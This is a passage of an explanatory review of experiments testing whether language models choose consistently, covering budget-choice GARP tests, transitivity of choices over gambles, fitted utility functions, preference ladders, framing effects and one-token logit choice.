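Developers often tell a model to play a role, such as a financial adviser, but in most of these experiments roles did not affect how consistently the model chose. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a person of a particular gender, age, education level or ethnicity, and its consistency scores stayed the same. Wang and colleagues tried 14 such roles, including occupations, on all four of their models and found no significant change in the CCEI.

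The same roles did change what the models chose in simple economic games, such as dividing money with another player. Wang and colleagues found that the role had a significant effect in about 36% of the comparisons. A role can evidently alter a model's preferences without making them less consistent.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the opposite. Wen instructed o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist, or a basic agent with no speciality. Across 100 runs of 25 rounds each, the mean CCEI was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert, 0.298 for the economist, and 0.916 for the basic agent. Wen attributes the specialists' low scores to their pursuing the goals of their own field, such as safety in biotechnology, and losing sight of overall consistency.

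There are reasons to doubt this result. By Wen's count, the basic agent had 99 GARP violations, compared with 88 for the biotechnology expert and 100 for the economist. If the roles did any harm, they made the violations larger rather than causing them. Wen also attributes a mean CCEI of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 to Chen and colleagues, whose own results for the original format are all above 0.99.

The specialists' scores are also strangely low. A run scores 0.127 only if the agent contradicts itself in rounds where the bundles it passed up would have cost at most about 13 of its 100 points. GPT-3.5 never averaged below 0.698, even in its worst format, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged above 0.95 in the ordinary format. An error in the prompts or in the processing of the answers seems at least as likely as an effect of expertise. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence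 on roles, because their models did about as well as people when they had no assigned role.

### Moral questions as a budget

All the experiments so far used two goods. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used five, which were answers to moral questions. In October 2024, Seror gave 39 models five statements to rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly.

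GARP assumes that the buyer prefers more to less, but few people want to agree as strongly as possible with every statement. Seror's method deals with this by varying the starting point. In one round, the model starts from 0 on all five statements and has a budget of 12 to spend on agreement. A step up the scale costs 2 for one of the statements and 1 for each of the others. In another round, it might start from 5 on all the statements and spend the budget on disagreement, or start from 5 on some and 0 on the rest. There are 32 starting points and five sets of prices, which makes 160 rounds. Because models often make arithmetic mistakes, Seror had them pick from a list of 100 combinations instead of working out their own answers. The list was drawn at random from the combinations that used up the budget exactly.

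The CCEIs were very low, between 0.167 and 0.417. Seror warns against reading them as a direct measure of inconsistency, because the lists often left out the answers that a consistent model would have chosen. Random choice is a better comparison, so for each model Seror simulated 1,000 agents that picked at random from the same lists. Two models, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, had a higher CCEI than at least 99% of these agents, and five more had a higher CCEI than at least 95%. Seror takes this as evidence that these seven models have approximately stable moral preferences.

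The evidence for stable preferences is weaker than it sounds. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95% threshold by luck. Seven is well above that, but one or two of the seven may still be flukes. Five other models, including a version of GPT-4, did worse than more than 95% of the random agents, and that is also more models than luck would explain. The models' choices therefore departed from randomness in both directions, but only doing better than random suggests stable preferences.

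There was also no sign that more capable models did better. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the sample, passed, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did not. Several models chose "Option 1" throughout, and a Mistral model added a note that its choice was random.

Seror also estimated the ideal answers of the seven models that passed. All were between 2.2 and 3.1 on the five-point scale, which Seror describes as neutral. But random picks would also average near the middle, because the rounds start from every corner of the scale. The estimates for Llama 3.2 1B were between 2.2 and 2.8, but it gave 0 to every statement when it could answer freely.

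### What two goods and 25 rounds can detect

Nobody appears to have published a GARP test of the budget choices of a model released in 2026. In a paper from August 2026, Andrews reviews the evidence and cites nothing later than the studies by Wen and Seror. Economists have used GARP for other purposes in newer work on AI. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP, to improve its predictions of what real consumers buy. Its predictions improved for 121 of 154 consumers, but this does not show whether a language model's own choices are consistent.

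Repeating the original task on today's models would probably not teach us much. GPT-4o already had a mean CCEI of 1.000 in the risk domain, so the task can no longer show whether a newer model is more consistent. The task is good at detecting agents that choose at random or buy more of whatever is more expensive, but much worse at detecting rare mistakes. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of rounds will get through 25 rounds without one 78% of the time (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). Running the task 100 times helps, but a model with a mean CCEI of 0.999 could still make an occasional large mistake, and a trader could look for the prices that trigger it.

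An agent can reduce its winnings in ways that never affect the score, however many rounds there are. Suppose a unit of asset A costs 2 points, a unit of asset B costs 1, and each asset has an equal chance of being the one that pays out. Spending all 100 points on A gives a 50% chance of winning 50, while spending them all on B gives a 50% chance of winning 100. An agent that cares only about its winnings should never spend everything on A here, since that is a dominated strategy. But if it buys only A in every round, whatever the prices, its choices satisfy GARP, because someone who wanted only A would make the same choices.

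Kim and colleagues found that when GPT-5 had seen only one of a customer's past choices, it could recommend putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive of two assets that were equally likely to pay out. Researchers have to check the purchases for dominated choices as well as contradictions to catch such mistakes.

The experiments also score each format separately. A model could spend equal amounts on the two goods under one wording and buy equal quantities under another, and get a CCEI of 1 both times. The example with prices of 1 and 9, and 3 and 6, shows that these two habits contradict each other when the purchases are combined. Andrews proposes describing the same budgets in several ways and testing all the answers as one set, so that contradictions between wordings count as violations. This test is more relevant to the coherence argument, because a trader can choose how to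 word an offer.

Andrews also recommends using more goods and more budgets, which is much easier with language models than with people, who get tired and need paying. With three or more goods, researchers could look for longer cycles of inconsistent choices, which in a two-good task cannot occur without a two-choice cycle. Seror's experiment had enough goods and rounds for this, but its random lists of options make the scores hard to interpret. Instead of choosing from a list, a large model that can do the arithmetic could state what it would buy across, say, ten goods and several hundred budgets.

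## Pairwise choices, preference cycles and fitted utility functions

Budget tasks only work for goods that a model can buy in varying amounts. Researchers test other preferences, such as those over gambles or political events, by asking the model to choose between two options at a time and looking for cycles. Because answers vary from run to run, a model that tends to choose according to a ranking can still produce a cycle by chance. Researchers therefore repeat each question many times and check whether the resulting choice probabilities are transitive, under either of two definitions.

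### Transitivity for a chooser that varies

Weak stochastic transitivity applies the ordinary definition to majority choices. Let P(A,B) be the probability that the model picks A over B. The condition is that

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

If this holds for every three options, some utility function gives a higher number to the option the model picks more often in each pair. A model meets this condition if it picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.7 each, even though its single answers will sometimes form a cycle.

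The mixture model of transitive preferences describes a chooser that draws a complete ranking at random for each question and answers according to it. Every ranking is transitive, but the chooser may use different ones at different times. P(A,B) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. With up to five options, a set of probabilities fits this description exactly when every three options satisfy

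P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose the chooser ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Both rankings must hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, A is above C. So the chooser must pick A over C at least that often.

A chooser can meet either condition without meeting the other. If the chooser in this example picks A over C only 60% of the time, its majority choices still fit the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture of rankings could produce its choice probabilities. Suppose instead that a chooser uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds. Its majority choices form a cycle, even though every ranking it uses is transitive.

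### Ten Llama models and a set of awkward gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested both conditions on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat models, trained further to answer users.

The gambles came from experiments on people. In one set, which the psychologist Amos Tversky used in 1969, the options run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. At each step, the chance rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents. People can form a preference cycle over such gambles, as the professor did over the three job offers. A person may choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because their chances look much alike, but choose the better chance when comparing the two at the ends, whose chances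 differ more.

Song and colleagues used five sets of five gambles, in six prompt formats that presented the chances and prizes differently. Each model saw every pair in both orders with ten random seeds, which made 60,000 trials in total. For each model, set and format, the researchers calculated two Bayes factors. Each compares how well the answers fit one of the transitivity conditions with how well they fit an alternative that allows any choice probabilities.

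Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten were against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format with percentages and dollar signs. Song and colleagues suggest that chat training may have caused the failures, perhaps by making answers more varied, but their experiment could not confirm this.

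The base models' lack of failures on the mixture test is weaker evidence of consistent choice than it seems, because a model can pass while ignoring the gambles. A model that always answers "Gamble 1" would appear to pick each gamble in exactly half of its trials, since the researchers combined the results from both presentation orders. Equal probabilities easily fit the mixture model, as ½ + ½ − ½ is well below 1. Only about 5% of all possible sets of probabilities for five options fit the mixture model, but about 95% of those that are plausible after 20 evenly split answers per pair do. This gives a Bayes factor of roughly 19 in favour of transitivity, well above the 3.16 that counts as substantial evidence.

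There is some reason to think the base models answered in this way. When Song and colleagues let the base version of Llama 3 8B continue freely, it wrote that it chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither. They therefore limited every model to a single token, which produced usable answers but also ruled out any reasoning beforehand. Counting how often each model picked the first gamble would show whether its choices depended on the prizes at all.

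### The four axioms of expected utility

Transitivity is one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four, it chooses as if it maximised expected utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for each axiom.

To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, such as whether the model would take $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". It failed if its choice depended on the order, or if it said the options were undecidable or incomparable. To test transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options and looked for cycles. One set was telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting someone die, and telling the truth, which also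 results in a death.

Continuity requires that if an agent prefers L to M and M to N, it is indifferent between M and some gamble between L and N. Tak and colleagues offered the model a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. As p rises, the model should switch from the $20 to the gamble and never switch back.

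Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two gambles leaves the preference between them unchanged. In symbols, for any probability α above zero, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when it weakly prefers

αL + (1 − α)N to αM + (1 − α)N.

The choices in the Allais paradox violate the independence axiom. Tak and colleagues' example is much easier. The model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, and receives $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the first option, including most people who make the Allais choices.

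Models with reasoning mode on satisfied the axioms more often than models without it, across several model families. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and they estimate utilities only for reasoning models. Telling a model to act as if it felt an emotion such as fear reduced its score slightly.

The scores for continuity and independence are weak evidence of a model's own preferences, because the prompts set maximising monetary gain as the model's goal. Reasoning may have helped mainly with the arithmetic, and the final answer did not always follow from it. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, the small model Qwen3 4B wrote at length that an AI cannot receive money, concluded that it should respond "Indifferent", and then answered "B".

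The completeness score also mixes two kinds of behaviour. A model that always picks whichever option comes first contradicts itself, because it chooses each option over the other when the order is swapped. A model that calls the options incomparable in both orders violates completeness but answers consistently, and leaving two options unranked need not leave an agent worse off.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

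The best-known evidence that language models have something like a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they averaged over both orders of the options. The answers had no consequences, so these are stated preferences rather than revealed ones.

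To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a random utility model of a type that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chooser picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw, so the probability of picking x over y is

P(x,y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

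where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x with a probability of Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed answers.

Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes would take a lot of compute, so the researchers began with a random selection. They fitted the utilities, then chose further pairs with similar estimated means and few comparisons so far. This concentrates the questions where the ranking is least certain. They judged the fit by how often the utilities predicted the majority choice for pairs left out of the fitting.

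Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They report that more capable models had more decisive preferences, that the fitted utilities predicted these models' choices better, and that the probability of a three-way cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips. For more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

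The fall in cycles may not be separate evidence from the rise in decidedness. Suppose two models rank three options the same way, but one follows the ranking with a probability of 0.7 on each pair and the other with a probability of 0.99. If each pair is asked once, the first model's answers will form a cycle 21% of the time and the second's 1% of the time. Both models satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. A count of cycles among majority choices would show whether larger models have better-ordered preferences or just answer more predictably.

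Mazeika and colleagues also examined why some models favoured a letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A" when it has to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50-50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better. Tak and colleagues would have counted the same answers as failures of completeness.

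Three sums of money cannot establish indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, an extra $50 should make it choose the money. If it kept answering "A" at $2,000, $3,000 and $5,000, it would be behaving more like someone who cannot rank the pyramids against the panda, or its habit of picking "A" would be outweighing a real but weak preference. The improvement in fit does not distinguish between these explanations, because averaging gives 50-50 in every case.

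### A hundred seven-step ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly beyond Mazeika and colleagues' fixed list of outcomes by improving or worsening outcomes from that list. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers B instead, its preferences form a cycle: A over B, B over the improved A, and the improved A over A.

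They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which together with the original formed a ladder of seven steps. For the outcome "A human is happy for ten minutes", the lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment and the highest is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the steps were in a clear order, and the 100 of 146 ladders that passed were kept.

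The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements from elsewhere in the list. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which measure how often the model chose the ladder's outcome, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the strict monotonicity test if it never falls from one step to the next.

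Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on scored highest, at 80.1%. The models could still rank the steps correctly. When they chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

Suppose that, from the lowest step to the highest, a model chooses the ladder's outcome 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20. The win rates are

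0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90.

This curve fails because it falls from the fourth step to the fifth. At the fourth step, the model is evenly split between the ladder's outcome and the comparison. At the fifth, the ladder's outcome is better, but the model chooses it 9 times and the comparison 11 times. If the model also prefers the fifth step to the fourth when it compares them directly, its majority choices are intransitive. But one different answer out of 140 would have made the curve pass.

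In a real case from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, chose between each step of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. The happiness outcome's win rate fell twice, from the third step to the fourth and from the sixth to the seventh. The first fall may be partly due to wording. The fourth step is always the original outcome, here the plain statement that a human is happy, while the third is a much longer description of "a mild, low-key happiness". If falls cluster around the fourth step in other ladders too, differences in style would explain some of them.

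At least 91 of the final 100 ladders may also contain a step that changes more than the intended property. GPT-5.5 checked each step for this, and only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed on all six steps, while 22 clearly failed. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 115 inconclusive ladders unless they failed another check. The models' near-perfect direct comparisons make this less worrying, since a model that ranks two steps correctly can evidently identify the better one.

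### How a good fit can coexist with reversals

Most of the failed curves still rose overall. Ajayi and colleagues found a statistically significant rising trend in 77.2% of all curves. They also measured how closely each set of win rates matched the nearest curve without reversals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the average was 0.932. The nearest curve could rise or fall, whichever fitted better, so this average alone does not show that win rates went up. The worked curve scores about 0.997 on this measure. Its nearest rising version changes only two values, replacing both 0.50 and 0.45 with 0.475.

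A step's position on the ladder also helped to predict new answers. The researchers fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which the model picked the ladder's outcome and one in which it did not, the formula scored the first higher 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the steps. A utility function can therefore predict a model's choices well but still miss the small reversals.

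Such reversals are easy to miss in Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy score, which counts only whether the fitted utilities predict the majority choice. Suppose a model picks an outcome over some alternative 90% of the time, but picks an improved version over the same alternative only 75% of the time. Utilities that rank both versions above the alternative predict the majority choice correctly in both cases. The researchers did include graded versions of some outcomes, such as 17 sums of money from $1 to $100 million, but the accuracy score treats these like any other outcomes.

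Some reversals even fit the random utility model exactly. Suppose the comparison statement has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. An outcome with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 beats it 84% of the time. An improved version with a mean of 1.2 but a variance of 3.5 beats it only about 73% of the time (Φ(0.6)). The improved version wins less often despite its higher mean because its utility varies much more.

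This explanation runs out when the model ranks the two versions reliably. In the example it would pick the improved version over the original only 54% of the time. Each set of utility draws amounts to a ranking, so a random utility model is a special case of the mixture model and has to satisfy the same inequality. Let A⁺ be the improved version of A, and X the comparison. Then

P(A⁺,A) + P(A,X) − P(A⁺,X) ≤ 1.

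If the language model always picks A⁺ over A, the first term is 1, and the win rate of A⁺ against X cannot be lower than that of A. The mixture model then requires strict monotonicity. If the language model picks A⁺ over A 97% of the time, the win rate of A⁺ against X can be at most three percentage points lower than that of A.

Weak stochastic transitivity is less strict. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75 doesn't violate it, because the majority choice stays the same. Only a fall that reaches or crosses one half can make the majority choices cyclic, and only such a cycle resembles the preferences that a money pump requires. Ajayi and colleagues describe the failures they sought as preference cycles, but their main score also counts falls that involve no cycle. They also define a measure based on crossings of one half but give no results for it.

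### Is the strict test too severe?

A model whose true probabilities are in order can still fail by chance. Ajayi and colleagues give the win rates 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a curve that passes. If these were a model's true probabilities and it answered each question independently 20 times, its observed curve would contain a fall more than half the time. Neighboring win rates differ by only two or three answers out of 20, and chance differences of that size are common.

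Ajayi and colleagues say that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, where answers vary less. That helps only if the model almost never slips and picks the outcome it likes less. Suppose it prefers the ladder's outcome at every step and picks it with a probability of 0.99. It would give the same answer all 140 times with a probability of 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24%. Some curves also pass because their slips happen to come at the lowest steps, which raises the overall chance of passing to about 31%. At a slip rate of one in a thousand, the model would pass about 89% of the time.

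On the other hand, the researchers set the temperature to 0. A model without reasoning should then give nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, so the 20 trials may provide little more information than one trial in each order. If the repeated answers within each order were identical, the only possible win rates would be 0, 0.5 and 1, and any fall would mean that the model had changed its answer for at least one order, which noise could not explain. But identical repeats would make the rising trends look more significant than they are, since the statistical test treats every trial as independent.

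The share of the 40.5% failure rate that is due to noise therefore depends on how repeatable the answers were. Ajayi and colleagues define two checks for this but report no figures for either. One resamples the answers to see how often chance alone would produce a fall, and the other counts only falls too large to be plausibly due to chance.

They do argue indirectly that the failures are more than noise. Without reasoning, an average of 68% of curves passed for ladders about life and species, but only 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. They argue that random error would have been spread evenly, but noise causes more falls when a model is close to undecided, as it may well be on contested subjects. The comparison also rests on only eight ladders: four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

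The test is too lenient in another respect, because a flat curve never falls. A model that answered "A" to everything would have a win rate of 0.5 at every step and a perfect score. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rates hardly changed between steps. With reasoning on, it had the highest share of curves without a fall but the lowest share with a significant rising trend (58.0%). Many of its flat curves may be sensible, since some comparison statements should beat every step of a ladder or lose to all of them. The score doesn't distinguish these from curves that are flat because the model ignored the improvements.

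The average score of 59.5% also sounds worse than it is, because a curve fails if it falls at any of six steps. If falls were independent, that score would correspond to a fall at about one step in 12. The rate would be about one in 28 for the best configuration and about one in five for the worst chat model.

### Reasoning and size

Ajayi and colleagues ran six models with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, five of them had more curves that never fell, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, improved the most.

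| Model | No falls, reasoning off | No falls, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

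*Share of curves that never fell, and share with a statistically significant rising trend, in the experiments by Ajayi and colleagues.*

The share of curves with a rising trend went down in all six models. One explanation is that reasoning makes a model more decided, so it picks the same side at every step and the curve goes flat. That would prevent falls in the curve without making the model better at taking improvements into account. This probably doesn't fully explain the GPT-5.4 models' results, since their win rates also moved closer to a curve without reversals. Tak and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning makes choices more consistent, so the evidence for this is fairly good, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

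Model size did not reliably predict consistency. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the larger GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model's preferences more consistent than the larger model's. They did not test this, and GPT-5.4 was the only model family they evaluated at several sizes.

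The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%, but this score is not comparable with the others because the researchers calculated it from the model's token probabilities instead of its sampled answers. These probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so a curve that is practically flat can fail because of a tiny fall. The same model had a rising trend in 87.4% of its curves. The other 15 configurations had an average score of 62.8%.

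These results weaken Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale but don't refute it. Their 23 models included some with as few as half a billion parameters, and much of the improvement they describe could come from models too small to answer the questions sensibly. Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly newer models, with a stricter measure that is sensitive to noise and flat curves. Larger models could have fewer cycles among their majority choices and still be no better at keeping small differences in order. Mazeika and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Someone could settle part of the disagreement with the existing answers from the ladder experiment, by counting how often a model's majority choices form a cycle between two steps and a comparison statement, and checking whether these cycles become rarer as models become more capable.

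## Rewording, irrelevant detail and preference reversals

A utility function gives an option the same value however the option is described. A utility maximiser therefore makes the same choice in any two questions that offer the same options with the same payoffs, unless it is indifferent. GPT-3.5 failed a version of this test. When Chen and colleagues restated the same prices in another form, its purchases became much less consistent.

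Other experiments describe gains as losses, change details that shouldn't matter (such as the order of the options), or ask for a price instead of a choice. A trader making an offer can usually control all of these, and so could exploit a model that is sensitive to them.

### The same money as a gain or a loss

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known test of wording in 1979. In one version, you have been given $1,000 and must choose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, you have been given $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who maximises the expected utility of money should take the safe option in both versions if

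u($1,500) > ½ × u($1,000) + ½ × u($2,000),

and the gamble in both if the inequality goes the other way. Most people take the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

A trader could profit from this pattern by describing the outcomes as gains and charging a small fee to replace the gamble with the safe option. The trader then describes the same outcomes as losses and charges another fee to switch back. An agent that dislikes losses for their own sake might not be contradicting itself, because the two versions are different for that agent. But if the agent cares only about how much money it ends up with, it has paid two fees to get back the gamble it started with.

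Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put both versions to each language model 100 times, at a temperature of 0.5. Both versions were in the same prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answers every time, so they contradicted themselves within a single reply. Llama 3 70B took the safe option in both versions every time.

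However, the researchers kept the original sums of money, and this problem appears in many textbooks, so the models may have learned the usual answers along with the question. A new story with different numbers would better test how they respond to gains and losses in general.

### Better beliefs, more human preferences

The problem was one of 16 that Bini and colleagues took from research on people. Six concerned preferences, including attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concerned beliefs, such as whether a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely next time. The researchers tested 12 models from 2022 to 2024, with a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of four developers. They classified an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory or the laws of probability, and as human-like if it matched the most common human mistake.

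Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs but less rational ones about preferences.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer rather than older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger rather than smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

*Change in the share of answers, in percentage points, in the experiments by Bini and colleagues.*

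The pattern is clearest in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave mostly rational answers to each of the ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Results for beliefs were similar in a separate forecasting task, where models predicted the next value from a chart of past values. The large models estimated fairly accurately how long the effect of a past change would last, while the smaller models overestimated it, as people do.

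Bini and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned human preferences from training on human feedback, and that more data and computing power have helped them answer probability questions correctly. They did not test either explanation.

The preference result counts somewhat against the coherence argument, which predicts that more capable models will show less exploitable inconsistency. But the evidence is limited. It rests on six questions, and not all of them test for contradictions. One tests for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. This preference departs from expected utility theory, but it doesn't involve answering the same problem differently when it is reworded. The comparison by size also treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o scores slightly higher on MMLU. All the models are at least two years old.

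Instructions to be rational helped little. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. The researchers then tried two longer prompts on three of the questions, including the one about gains and losses. One prompt added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility from total wealth, which should have removed the difference between the gain and loss versions, but it had no significant effect. The other added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid those mistakes. It lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points compared with the short instruction, perhaps because the summary brought up the typical human answers.

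### Loss frames in auctions

Researchers can use auctions to measure framing effects in money. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had language models bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $30 and you bid $27. If the highest rival bid is $28, you miss the chance to buy the item for $28 and gain $2. If the highest rival bid is below $27 or above $30, your lower bid makes no difference. Underbidding can therefore only reduce your earnings.

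Each auction had three bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $49. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $2.67 below their values. Other prompts reworded the payoffs without changing the rules. In the loss frame, the bidder started with a sum of money and the prompt described the outcomes as losses from it. Underbidding increased to $3.44. In the endowment frame, the prompt described the payment as a deduction from the bidder's initial money, and underbidding increased to $3.40. A gain frame reduced underbidding slightly, to $2.51.

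These changes have little effect on earnings. Suppose a bidder with a value of $30 faces two rivals who bid their own values, each equally likely to be anything up to $50. Bidding $30 would earn it $3.60 on average. Bidding $2.67 too low costs it about 8 cents, and bidding $3.44 too low about 13 cents. The loss is small because a rival's bid rarely falls between the bidder's value and its bid.

The endowment result is also uncertain. When Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the errors regardless of direction and corrected for the number of prompts they had tried, the effect was no longer significant at the usual level. They chose models that made enough mistakes to study, and found that more capable models already bid close to their assigned values. Because the prompt set those values, the experiment shows how well the models pursued a given goal, not whether their own preferences changed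 with the wording.

### Why a one-token choice is a logit model

The order and labels of the options also affect choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured these effects by asking each model to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, described by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The model had to reply with one letter, a single token, without any reasoning.

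A model's token probabilities come from scores, which engineers call logits. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores for the two letters, T is the temperature, and we ignore all other tokens, the probability of answering "A" is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/T)).

A gap of 0.405 between the scores, for example, gives a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1.

Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden developed the conditional logit model. Like the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted, it adds a random amount to each option's utility. In McFadden's model, the random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two of them therefore follows a logistic distribution, which produces exactly this formula. Buchanan and Foster prove that the result holds for a language model's whole vocabulary, with the scores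 as utilities and the temperature as the size of the random amounts.

This is useful because researchers can directly read the scores of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Mazeika and colleagues had to estimate utilities from repeated answers, as economists do with people. But the formula does not show that a model has preferences, because it describes how the software turns any scores, even meaningless ones, into a choice. The scores behave like the utilities of the portfolios only if they stay consistent with one another when the prompt changes. The proof also covers only choices made in a single token, not those a model makes after reasoning.

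### Labels, order and an unwanted option

Buchanan and Foster used six diagnostics to check whether the scores behaved like utilities. They tested seven open-weight models and five others, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. For those five, they mostly had to rely on repeated answers.

| Diagnostic | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability is on the labels offered | 0.758–1.000 |
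| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs fit one ranking | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the model goes from disfavouring it to favouring it, passing through 50-50 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Identical portfolios labelled A and B get equal probabilities | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their relative odds unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

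*The six diagnostics and the models' average scores in the experiments by Buchanan and Foster.*

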